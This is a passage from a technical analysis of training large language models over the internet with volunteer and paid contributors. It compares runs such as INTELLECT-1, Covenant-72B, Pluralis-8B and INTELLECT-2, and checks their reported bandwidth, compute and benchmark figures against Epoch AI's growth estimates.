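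The finished model was weak for its size. Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-7B, an older and smaller model that Meta released in 2023, and LLaMA-2-7B scored higher on all seven of their benchmarks. The widest gap was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where LLaMA-2-7B scored 41.7 per cent and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, compared with 25 for random guessing. LLaMA-2-7B had trained with about 40 per cent more computation and on different text, so DiLoCo may not be the reason INTELLECT-1 scored lower. For its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started from a model that another company had pre-trained, and used outside machines for reinforcement learning.

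Nous Research intended Psyche, the network behind Consilience 40B, to be more open than the Consilience run was. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes a system that lets anyone help train large language models, using many kinds of idle hardware around the world. Consilience admitted only approved participants. It used DeMo, in which each participant holds a copy of the whole model. At 12 bytes per weight, the model's 40 billion weights take 480 gigabytes, so each participant needed a server with several large chips.

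Lidin and colleagues tested a saved copy of Consilience that had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its training had used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's, but it did worse on all seven benchmarks. Its MMLU score of 24.2 per cent was no better than guessing.

DeMo probably accounts for only part of this. In small-scale tests by Sarfi and colleagues, its loss was about 5 per cent higher than that of standard training. By the conversion from the DiLoCo scaling study, that is equivalent to losing two-thirds of the training compute, which would still leave Consilience with more compute than INTELLECT-1 had. The training text may have mattered too, because Consilience also trained on other languages and code, while the benchmarks are in English. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as ongoing, so the saved copy may have been made before the final period of training with small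 step sizes, which usually improves a model's scores.

### Who trained Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, was open. The company Covenant AI organised it with researchers from the Montreal institute Mila. Participants registered on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI-related computing. They trained with SparseLoCo, and Gauntlet determined whose updates were merged and how much each participant was paid.

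Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join. Each participant held a full copy of the model, which at 20 bytes per weight takes 1.44 terabytes, roughly the combined memory of eight B200s. Holding the same amount would take 60 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Lidin and colleagues reduced the load on the chips by moving data not in immediate use to the server's ordinary memory, but the requirement was still far beyond a home computer.

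An average of 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round. The system merged at most 20 and on average 16.9, so almost a third of the submissions were left out. The organisers deliberately kept spare participants so that they could immediately replace anyone who left. Gauntlet also rejected submissions that looked poor or copied. If each participant contributed the minimum number of chips, a typical round used the work of only about 135 chips, compared with 16,384 older chips for Llama 3 405B.

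At least 70 different participant identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues consider this a lower limit on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the number of people or firms could be lower than 70.

The published settings make it possible to estimate how long the run took. In each round, a participant trained for 30 inner steps on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens:

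30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million tokens

With an average of 16.9 participants, each round processed about 199 million tokens, so the main phase of 1.09 trillion tokens needed about 5,500 rounds. A round lasted just over 21 minutes, so the phase would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

Too few participants joined for the run to reach its token target on the original schedule, so for 13,500 steps the team stopped lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of the inner steps. Later, at around 110,000 inner steps, the loss stopped improving, and the team got it improving again by cutting the outer step size from 1 to 0.65. The run depended on experts who watched it and could change the settings for everyone, even though outsiders supplied the computing.

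Lidin and colleagues put compute utilisation at 94.5 per cent, because each round had a fixed 20 minutes for computing and an average of 70 seconds for communication. This figure counts all 20 minutes as computing, even if a server finished its 30 steps early. A different measure compares the useful arithmetic with what the chips could do at full speed:

11.8 million × 6 × 72 billion ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

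Eight B200s can do about 18 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the servers reached about 24 per cent of their maximum. Meta reported about 40 per cent for Llama 3 405B. The internet connection can't explain most of this difference, because the calculation leaves out communication time.

Covenant-72B is strong evidence that an open network can train a large model if it pays its participants. It is almost no evidence about unpaid volunteers, since few people own a server with eight B200s and everyone who joined knew they could be paid.

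### The speed of Covenant's connections

Lidin and colleagues write that the model trained over "commodity internet" links, with each node limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These speeds are inconsistent with the reported 70 seconds of communication.

Covenant's participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values, at 14 bits each:

72 billion × 64/4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 15.8 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

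A participant uploads this once to a storage service run by Cloudflare, then downloads the updates of all the others, which total about 37 gigabytes when 20 take part. The next table gives the transfer times if the limits are in megabits per second, as written, and if they are really in megabytes per second, a unit eight times larger.

| Transfer | Limits in megabits | Limits in megabytes |
|---|---|---|
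| Upload own update | 143 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Download 19 others | 599 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Reported time for all communication | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |

If the speeds are in megabits, the upload alone takes twice the reported total, and the downloads take ten minutes. More efficient encoding would not close the gap. In theory, each position can be recorded in 7.4 bits instead of 12, but the team found that getting close to this limit slowed the system down too much, and even at 7.4 bits the downloads would take almost seven minutes. If the speeds are in megabytes, the times are much closer to the reported total. The upload and downloads together take 93 seconds with 20 participants and about 81 with the average of 16.9, and they may have partly overlapped.

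The figures that Lidin and colleagues quote from the SparseLoCo paper have the same problem, so that paper doesn't settle the question. They are for 15 participants training a model with 8 billion parameters, with the same two limits and a communication time of 12 seconds. With the same compression, each update would be about 219 megabytes. At 110 megabits per second, the upload would take 16 seconds, and the downloads would take another 49. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the upload and downloads would take about 8 seconds in total, which leaves some time for compressing and merging the updates. Most likely, both papers give speeds in megabytes per second but label them as megabits.

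If so, participants could download at up to 4 gigabits per second and upload at up to 880 megabits per second, which is normal for a server in a data centre but unusual for a home. "Commodity internet" would then mean that the servers used the public internet instead of private cables, not that they had household connections.

The method could still work over links of 500 and 110 megabits per second, but less efficiently. Communication would take 10 to 12 minutes per round, so the servers would spend 62 to 67 per cent of their time computing. Without compression, a single upload would take almost six hours. A home participant would also have to download more than 2 terabytes a day to receive every update from 68 rounds.

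### Covenant-72B against older models

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres: LLaMA-2-70B from Meta and K2 from LLM360, a group that publishes the full details of its training. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
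| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
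| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Training compute, 10²³ FLOP | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

Covenant-72B performed far better than the two earlier internet-trained models. It scored higher than K2 on three of the seven benchmarks with 13 per cent less computation. It scored higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two and nearly as high on most of the others, with just over half the computation.

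But both comparison models were old by 2026. LLaMA-2 came out in July 2023 and K2 in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, has a ninth as many parameters as Covenant-72B and about the same MMLU score. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with about 1.5 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, but it is much cheaper to run. Someone choosing a model in 2026 would have had little reason to pick Covenant-72B on these scores.

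The comparison with LLaMA-2 also unfairly favours Covenant-72B, because methods of preparing training text have improved since LLaMA-2 was trained. Covenant-72B trained mostly on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text from 2024. Its last 14.2 billion tokens were selected material, more than a quarter of it instructions and answers. A data-centre run with the same text might have beaten LLaMA-2-70B by a wider margin. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not controlled, and think that differences in data and training recipe explain most of the gaps, both where Covenant-72B did better and where it did worse. In their small-scale experiments with the same data, SparseLoCo did better than standard training on the kinds of test where Covenant-72B did well.

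The team then adapted the model to conversation by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, without the network of participants. The resulting chat model scored 64.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, against 45.5 for K2's chat version. It also solved more competition mathematics problems (26.3 per cent against 19.1) but fewer school-level word problems (63.9 per cent against 79.0). On MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a story, it scored slightly below even the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B.

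Covenant AI published the model under a licence that lets anyone use it for free, so the participants gained no special rights to it. Their reward was the cryptocurrency they earned during training.

### Who contributed to Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B from 14 May to 23 June 2026, mostly on graphics cards that individuals can buy. In Node-0, its earlier run, all the machines in a stage had to exchange compressed gradients before each step. Waiting for these exchanges limited the speed, so Pluralis switched to averaging weights in the background for Pluralis-8B.

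Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps and then let outsiders join. A contributor needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. To show that the system didn't depend on data-centre chips, it turned them all away except the L40S. Of the 330 contributed nodes, 55 per cent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, both gaming cards.

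Many of these cards were probably not in home computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, several times as much as an expensive gaming computer has, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Such machines are typical of companies that rent out graphics cards by the hour. Between late May and late June, the share of active nodes using the RTX 4090, a consumer card, fell from 32 to 9 per cent, while the share using the L40S, a professional card, rose from 29 to 35 per cent, making it the most common.

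Avraham and colleagues thank 176 node operators and mention no payment. A public dashboard showed each contributor's score and rank, much like the SETI@home leaderboards. Some contributors may also have hoped for a later reward, because Pluralis's long-term plan is for the people who train a model to own it together and share its value.

More people wanted to join the Pluralis run than it could take. Pluralis admitted at most 60 contributed nodes at once, and the run reached that limit within two days and stayed there. Of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests, 208 got in. Successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and others quickly replaced those that left.

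The demand is encouraging for volunteer training, but raising the limit would not have been simple. More nodes in a stage make it harder to keep the copies of its weights aligned. When contributors first joined, lookups in the shared directory took about ten times as long as before, and averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long. Pluralis decided against adding its own machines to the slowest stage because it expected the extra copies to harm training more than the added speed would help.

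### How much of the work contributors did

Besides running the first and last of the seven stages alone, Pluralis kept four machines in each of the five middle stages, where contributors added about 12. Avraham and colleagues give the nominal speed of each stage, meaning the speed in the manufacturers' specifications, and the share of it that went into useful arithmetic. Multiplying the two shows where the work took place:

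| Stages | Company machines | Contributed machines | Share of nominal speed | Share of arithmetic done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 10% | 16% |
| Five middle stages | 20 | about 60 | 70% | 56% |
| Last | 16 | 0 | 20% | 29% |

The company's first and last stages supplied 30 per cent of the nominal speed but did about 44 per cent of the arithmetic, because their cards were idle less often.

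Contributors shared the rest with the 20 machines the company ran in the middle stages. If those machines were as fast as the company's others, contributors supplied about 64 per cent of the speed there. If work was also divided in proportion to speed, they did about 35 per cent of all the arithmetic after the run opened. The true share may be lower, because the system sends more work to machines with shorter delays, and the company's machines had better connections. Pluralis-8B was therefore a company's training run with substantial help from outsiders, and Avraham and colleagues write that it "was not decentralized".

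They also write that no single party ever held all the weights. That applies only to the contributors, who could not join the first or last stage. Pluralis ran machines in every stage and saved copies of the model as it trained, so it could put the whole model together.

### Efficiency and training loss

Once the run had settled, it processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that the cards could nominally perform. Avraham and colleagues found that their system was 63 per cent as efficient as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on H100 chips in a data centre, based on published figures for that model. The run's machines, about 100 in all, had the nominal speed of 40 H100s but did the work of about 25 H100s in a data centre.

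The 63 per cent is an average over the company's machines and everyone else's. Cards were busy more than 80 per cent of the time in the first and last stages, but only 42 to 50 per cent in the middle stages, partly because Pluralis kept more machines there than it needed so that departures would not slow the whole pipeline. Slow connections also left cards idle. A typical node in the middle stages waited 139 milliseconds for data and computed for 276, but fast cards on slow connections spent more time waiting than computing. A run with contributors in every stage would probably be less efficient.

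The training loss ended at 2.41. The centralised reference run had a slightly lower loss at the same step, but it used the same compression and weight averaging, so the comparison cannot show how much either method raised the loss.

The centralised run also stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the main run. Around step 40,000 of the main run, many contributors left at once, and the loss took a few thousand steps to recover. There was no longer a centralised run for comparison, so any lasting damage would be hard to detect.

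The final loss also understates what the system could have achieved. Pluralis had set the learning rate to fall gradually over 154,900 steps, enough to use all 1.3 trillion tokens of its dataset, but ended the run after 60,000, when the rate was still about 63 per cent of its peak. Models usually improve markedly as the learning rate approaches zero.

Pluralis has published Agora's code, so other groups with enough reliable machines can organise runs of their own.

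### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT, a community project from 2026, is the most similar to SETI@home. Participants are meant to download a program and use their own computers to help train a shared model. *Crowd-v1*, the description published with CrowdGPT's first model, calls the model "training-ready". The model's weights are random numbers, so it cannot yet produce meaningful text, and the project has not reported any training results.

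The description gives two sizes for the model, 657.8 million parameters and 502 million. The parameters in the layers and the token table add up to exactly the larger figure. The same design would have the smaller number of parameters if its vocabulary were about 50,000 tokens instead of 151,669, so the smaller figure is probably left over from an earlier version.

Unlike Covenant-72B, this model would fit on a good home graphics card, since at 20 bytes per weight it takes about 13 gigabytes before processing any text. But a model this small hardly needs volunteers. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used in the DiLoCo scaling study, would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single RTX 4090 doing 60 trillion useful operations per second would finish in about ten days. Volunteers would help much only if CrowdGPT trained the model on far more text or moved to a larger one.

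The project publishes checksums, short codes that let participants confirm they have downloaded the correct starting weights. Checksums do not protect the model from false updates once training begins, so a project that admits anyone would need further checks. The model's page recorded 712 downloads in a month, but the people who downloaded it may not have contributed a computer.

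## Reinforcement learning over the internet

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer with the others to the same question. In its simplest form:

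advantage = the answer's score − the group's average score

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

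Generating answers for reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because they don't have to exchange anything with each other while they work. Each machine does need a copy of the model. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text, which a home connection can upload in a fraction of a second. Updating the weights takes the same forward and backward passes as pre-training, and the same heavy traffic if many machines share the work, so an organiser can keep that part on one cluster.

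Unlike the program that SETI@home volunteers ran, the model changes after every training step. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating answers with slightly old weights while the new ones download. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With weights up to four steps old, the model's scores rose just as they did with current weights. The test used short answers, so it is weaker evidence for large models that write long ones.

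### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in 2025 as an open run. It started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers had already used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. The training set contained 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming problems. In each round, contributors' nodes generated 16 answers to each of 256 questions, and a trusted cluster used those 4,096 answers for eight optimiser steps.

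Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800. Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name, at least one of whom appears to be a co-author. The list may be incomplete, but a few operators probably supplied most of the nodes.

Sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights took an average of 14 minutes per round. In a run with shorter answers, contributors then needed about 22 minutes to produce a full batch of checked answers, about as long as the cluster took to train on one. In the main run, with longer answers, a batch took about 29 minutes and training took 21. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the overlap as nearly perfect, but these times suggest that the cluster had to wait for part of each round.

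According to the paper, writing answers took four to four and a half times as much computing as training, so contributors did about 80 per cent of the computing. In Pluralis-8B, they did perhaps 35 per cent. The paper's ratio is surprisingly high if it counts arithmetic, because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it. To do four times as much arithmetic as the cluster, contributors would have had to write about 12 tokens for every one it trained on.

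That is possible, because the system threw away every question on which all 16 answers got the same score, and QwQ-32B could already solve many of the problems. The ratio may instead compare the capacity of the machines. As Epoch AI points out, the speed of a chip's memory limits how fast it can write text, so writing takes more chip time than the arithmetic alone would suggest.

### Checking the answers

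Contributors to INTELLECT-2 sent only answers and scores, so their work took much less computation to check than updates to the model's weights, which a checker may have to recompute in full. A model has to generate an answer one token at a time, but it can process a finished answer in a single pass.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes the checking method. The contributor's machine records a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then runs the answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences between graphics cards. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 80 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and the validators checked only a random sample of answers. In tests, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical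 precision, with no false alarms.

A contributor could still cheat by writing the answer with a small, fast model and then running it through the large one to get a valid fingerprint. The validators therefore also checked how probable the large model found each token. When the large model wrote the answer, most of the probabilities are close to 1, but text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0. To catch contributors who cut answers short to save computation, the validators required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10 per cent. A formula based on the node's address assigned the questions, so contributors could not pick easy ones. If an answer file failed a check, the system penalised the node and removed it from the run.

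The scores had weaker protection. Contributors' machines ran the programs that the model wrote, and the published checks require only that reported scores fall within a permitted range, so a dishonest node could apparently submit a genuine answer with a false score. The organisers could prevent this by rescoring the answers themselves, which is easy for mathematics but means running all the code again for programming problems.

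### How much the model improved

INTELLECT-2's scores on its training problems rose significantly, but its results on other tests barely changed:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

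The largest gain, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, amounts to less than one question on the 30-question exam. The training was also meant to teach the model to keep to a requested length, but the model had not learned this by the end of the run.

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. However, *RLAX* (2025) reports a 12.8 per cent improvement from the same model after less than 13 hours on 1,024 of Google's AI chips. That figure is for pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it suggests that QwQ-32B still had room to improve. Without a centralised run on the same problems, nobody can tell whether using scattered machines limited INTELLECT-2's gains. The choice of training problems, the length of the run or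 instability during training could also explain the result.

### Sending new weights

At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for Pluralis-8B, a node would need 41 minutes to download INTELLECT-2's weights, about twice as long as a training step. Several papers have since found that most of this traffic is unnecessary.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of the weights on the machines that generate answers stay exactly the same from one optimiser step to the next. Those machines store weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can register a change only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by only 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps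 in the same direction to change the stored value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes add up.

The PULSESync method sends only the weights that have changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduces each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving machine ends up with exactly the same weights as if it had downloaded the whole model. More than 98 per cent of the weights stayed the same over eight optimiser steps, which is the number between transfers in INTELLECT-2. If that also holds for a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2's transfers would shrink to about 1.2 gigabytes and take 50 seconds instead of 41 minutes. A new participant would still have to download the full model once.

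*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a roughly hundredfold reduction without loss of information, and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) applies the same kind of compression to models with a trillion parameters. Miahi and Belilovsky used PULSESync in a live run over the public internet, where it cut traffic more than a hundredfold without affecting training.

In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system on graphics cards in up to four regions of the world, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Training speed came within 9 per cent of that of an ideal single data centre. Because cards without special network links are cheaper to rent, the system processed 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster. The test is good evidence that ordinary network links are fast enough, but it involved no volunteers. In December 2025, Epoch AI still ranked INTELLECT-2 as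 the largest reinforcement learning run over the internet, and no open run with published test results appears to have overtaken it in 2026.

Spreading the training itself over the internet is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky also adapted DiLoCo to reinforcement learning and compressed its updates more than 17-fold, with no loss of quality in tests on four models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they calculate that a training node would need a connection of about 2.6 gigabits per second to spend 90 per cent of its time computing. A node that only generates answers would need 0.2 gigabits per second, a speed many homes have.

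### Memory and SYNTHETIC-2

Writing answers takes much less memory than training because a node needs only the weights, at 2 bytes each, and some space for the text in progress. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters still take 64 gigabytes, more than two 24-gigabyte home graphics cards can hold.

In mid-2025, Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project used outside machines to write answers for a public dataset, splitting larger models between nodes. The project did not train the models. The launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), invited everyone from owners of consumer cards to operators of large clusters, with no waiting list. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 graphics cards joined in three days and produced four million answers. At least 736 of the cards, or 59 per cent, were H100s and H200s in servers with eight chips each. Home cards took part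 but probably did a small share of the work.

The project also tested an improved version of TOPLOC on a large scale. Checking an answer took on average one twenty-fifth of the computing needed to generate it again. The system wrongly penalised contributors 37 times. It also checked that machines had followed instructions when making the random choices involved in generating an answer, so that contributors could not generate several answers and submit only the one they preferred.

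*Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes a way to avoid both the memory problem and the transfer of weights. Each participant trains their own model, which can be small enough to fit on their graphics card, and shares its answers with the others. Participants can learn from each other's answers, but they end up with many separate models instead of one large one.

### INTELLECT-3's central cluster

In July 2025, Prime Intellect said that its next step would be another distributed reinforcement learning run, and that for its INTELLECT-3 model it wanted to add programming and research tasks that use software tools. It then trained the model on a central cluster of 512 H200 chips, connected by links of 400 gigabits per second.

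*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters that uses 12 billion of them for each token. The model started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. During reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated answers and 16 trained the model. It scored 88.0 per cent on AIME 2025 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.0 and 61.5 for Z.ai's finished version of the same starting model. These gains reflect both reinforcement learning and earlier training on example answers.

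In some of the new tasks, the model had to repair real software over as many as 200 rounds of commands. Code written by a model may be faulty or harmful, so it has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer. For programming problems alone, the company ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. Jaghouar and colleagues had already warned that contributors' machines would need stronger isolation for such tasks. But the sandboxes could stay in a data centre while volunteers' machines generated the text. A delay of 0.1 seconds per round would add only 20 seconds to a 200-round task, while a training step took about 25 minutes.

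Outdated weights are a bigger problem when answers are long. INTELLECT-3's servers loaded new weights partway through an answer, because steps took more than twice as long otherwise. The system discarded any answer written with more than eight successive versions of the model. At 2 bytes each, the weights total 212 gigabytes and would take about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's transfer speed. Miahi and Belilovsky published their compression method only after INTELLECT-3 was finished. They warn that weights may change differently with optimisers other than Adam, and INTELLECT-3 used Muon.

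Neither the technical report nor Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, the announcement of the model, gives a reason why the company stopped using outside machines. The slow transfer of weights and the complexity of the sandboxes are plausible reasons. The company may also have had a commercial motive, because it was preparing to sell access to the same training system, and INTELLECT-3 showed customers what that system could do. The company kept the asynchronous method it had developed for INTELLECT-2. The announcement calls this method the only practical way to scale up training on long agent tasks.

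## Estimates of how far volunteer training could grow

Prime Intellect moved to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, and the runs that stayed on the internet remained far smaller than those of the leading AI companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training at the scale of the largest models is probably feasible over the internet, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

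### Growth since 2020

The largest internet pre-training runs Epoch AI knew of had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest commercial models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 5-fold a year for the leading companies. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Epoch AI estimates that it would take five and a half years, until the middle of 2031.

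The growth rate is less certain than it looks. A 600,000-fold rise over five full years works out to 14-fold growth a year, and catching up at that rate would take about six and a half years.

The trend also mixes unpaid volunteers, paid networks and invited partners. Investors funded much of the growth. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in the most prominent startups by mid-2025. Unpaid contributions have grown much more slowly. Volunteers contributed at most 10²¹ FLOP to sahajBERT in 2021, and outside contributors provided perhaps 1.1 × 10²² to Pluralis-8B in 2026, an increase of 1.6-fold a year. If sahajBERT used only a tenth of its upper limit, the rate rises to 2.6-fold, still slower than at the leading companies. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Pluralis turned many applicants away, but unpaid contributions have shown nothing close to 20-fold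 growth.

Even with paid networks included, growth seems to have stalled in 2026. Another 20-fold rise would have taken the largest run to about 10²⁵ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B, the largest run with published results, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI gave a year earlier. A larger run may be under way. If the leading companies' training runs kept growing fivefold a year, one flat year delays catching up with them by about two years.

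Epoch AI also compared speeds. It credits Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the 3 × 10²⁰ it expects from Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The network's figure is probably about ten times too high. Covenant-72B's published settings imply:

199 million tokens × 6 × 72 billion ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Epoch AI itself concludes that the largest networks could grow 30-fold before they match Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which also implies a lower present speed, about 8 × 10¹⁶. The Atlanta site would then be roughly 4,000 times faster. Part of that difference comes from assuming that Microsoft's chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which is about twice as fast as using 16-bit ones.

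### Folding@home

To judge how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at three existing pools of computing power. Folding@home is the only one that consisted of volunteers. Its peak came in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it was faster than the world's 500 top supercomputers combined. A training run at that speed for 100 days would use:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

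That is similar to the compute behind GPT-4 and Llama 3, and 44 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

Folding@home is good evidence that very many people will lend a computer to a cause they care about. It is weaker evidence that they would lend one to train a language model, because its volunteers were helping to study a new and frightening disease. Its peak participation was also higher than its average, and a training run would need the machines for months.

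Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the FLOP figure to AI, because training is very different from Folding@home's independent jobs. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors, and Kryś and colleagues calculate that the cards did 94 per cent of the work. Each card therefore averaged about 8 trillion operations per second. A recent gaming card such as the RTX 4090 can do perhaps 60 trillion in training, so the same number of volunteers with the best home cards might reach seven times the old peak. This is an upper limit for a crowd of that size, because few people own such a card.

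### Bitcoin

Bitcoin's network relies on payment. Its machines compete for new coins by trying to solve a numerical puzzle. Epoch AI values the network by multiplying its speed, 943 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses at the puzzle), by the $30 million that the mining company IREN reported spending per exahash per second. This gives about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

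Bitcoin mining chips do only one calculation and cannot train a model, so Bitcoin is relevant only as evidence that owners with no common employer will buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines if they expect the rewards to exceed the cost. Covenant AI pays its participants in cryptocurrency to create the same incentive. But nobody has shown that a training network could offer rewards on Bitcoin's scale, and a company that fills a hall with mining machines is investing for profit rather than volunteering a spare computer.

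The value of Bitcoin's equipment is also less impressive than it was, because Anthropic, at its latest rate, spends more than that on computing in a year. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI's broadest comparison is with all the AI chips made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In December 2025 those chips had the computing power of 15.7 million H100s. The largest single data centres, such as Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Many of the other chips may sit idle for long periods.

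Even a small share would be enough for a very large run. Suppose 1 per cent of the stock, or 157,000 H100s, trained a model for 100 days at 30 per cent of their nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

157,000 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

However, a chip may be idle only briefly, and its owner may not be willing to lend it. Large companies own much of the stock. Owners can rent out unused chips or sell the time to an AI company, and Anthropic's spending shows how much buyers will pay. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues called for a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from home cards and small and medium-sized clusters. Epoch AI's count of AI chips doesn't provide that estimate, so the most important figure for volunteer training is still unknown.

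### How long the growth could last

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs, that would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute as in 2025. According to Epoch AI, compute could therefore keep growing at the current rate for three to six years.

The published range is too long for growth of 20-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The range instead matches growth of fourfold a year, which is how fast the internet runs were gaining on the leading companies, rather than how fast they were growing. It would be right only if the limits rose fivefold a year, which is unlikely for either the number of willing volunteers or the value of Bitcoin's equipment. If growth had continued at 20-fold a year, the internet runs would have reached the Folding@home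 limit in early 2027 and the Bitcoin limit in late 2028.

Volunteer training that reached the Bitcoin limit would still be behind the frontier. If the frontier grew fivefold a year, it would by then be almost a hundred times beyond Grok 4.

### The gap at the end of 2026

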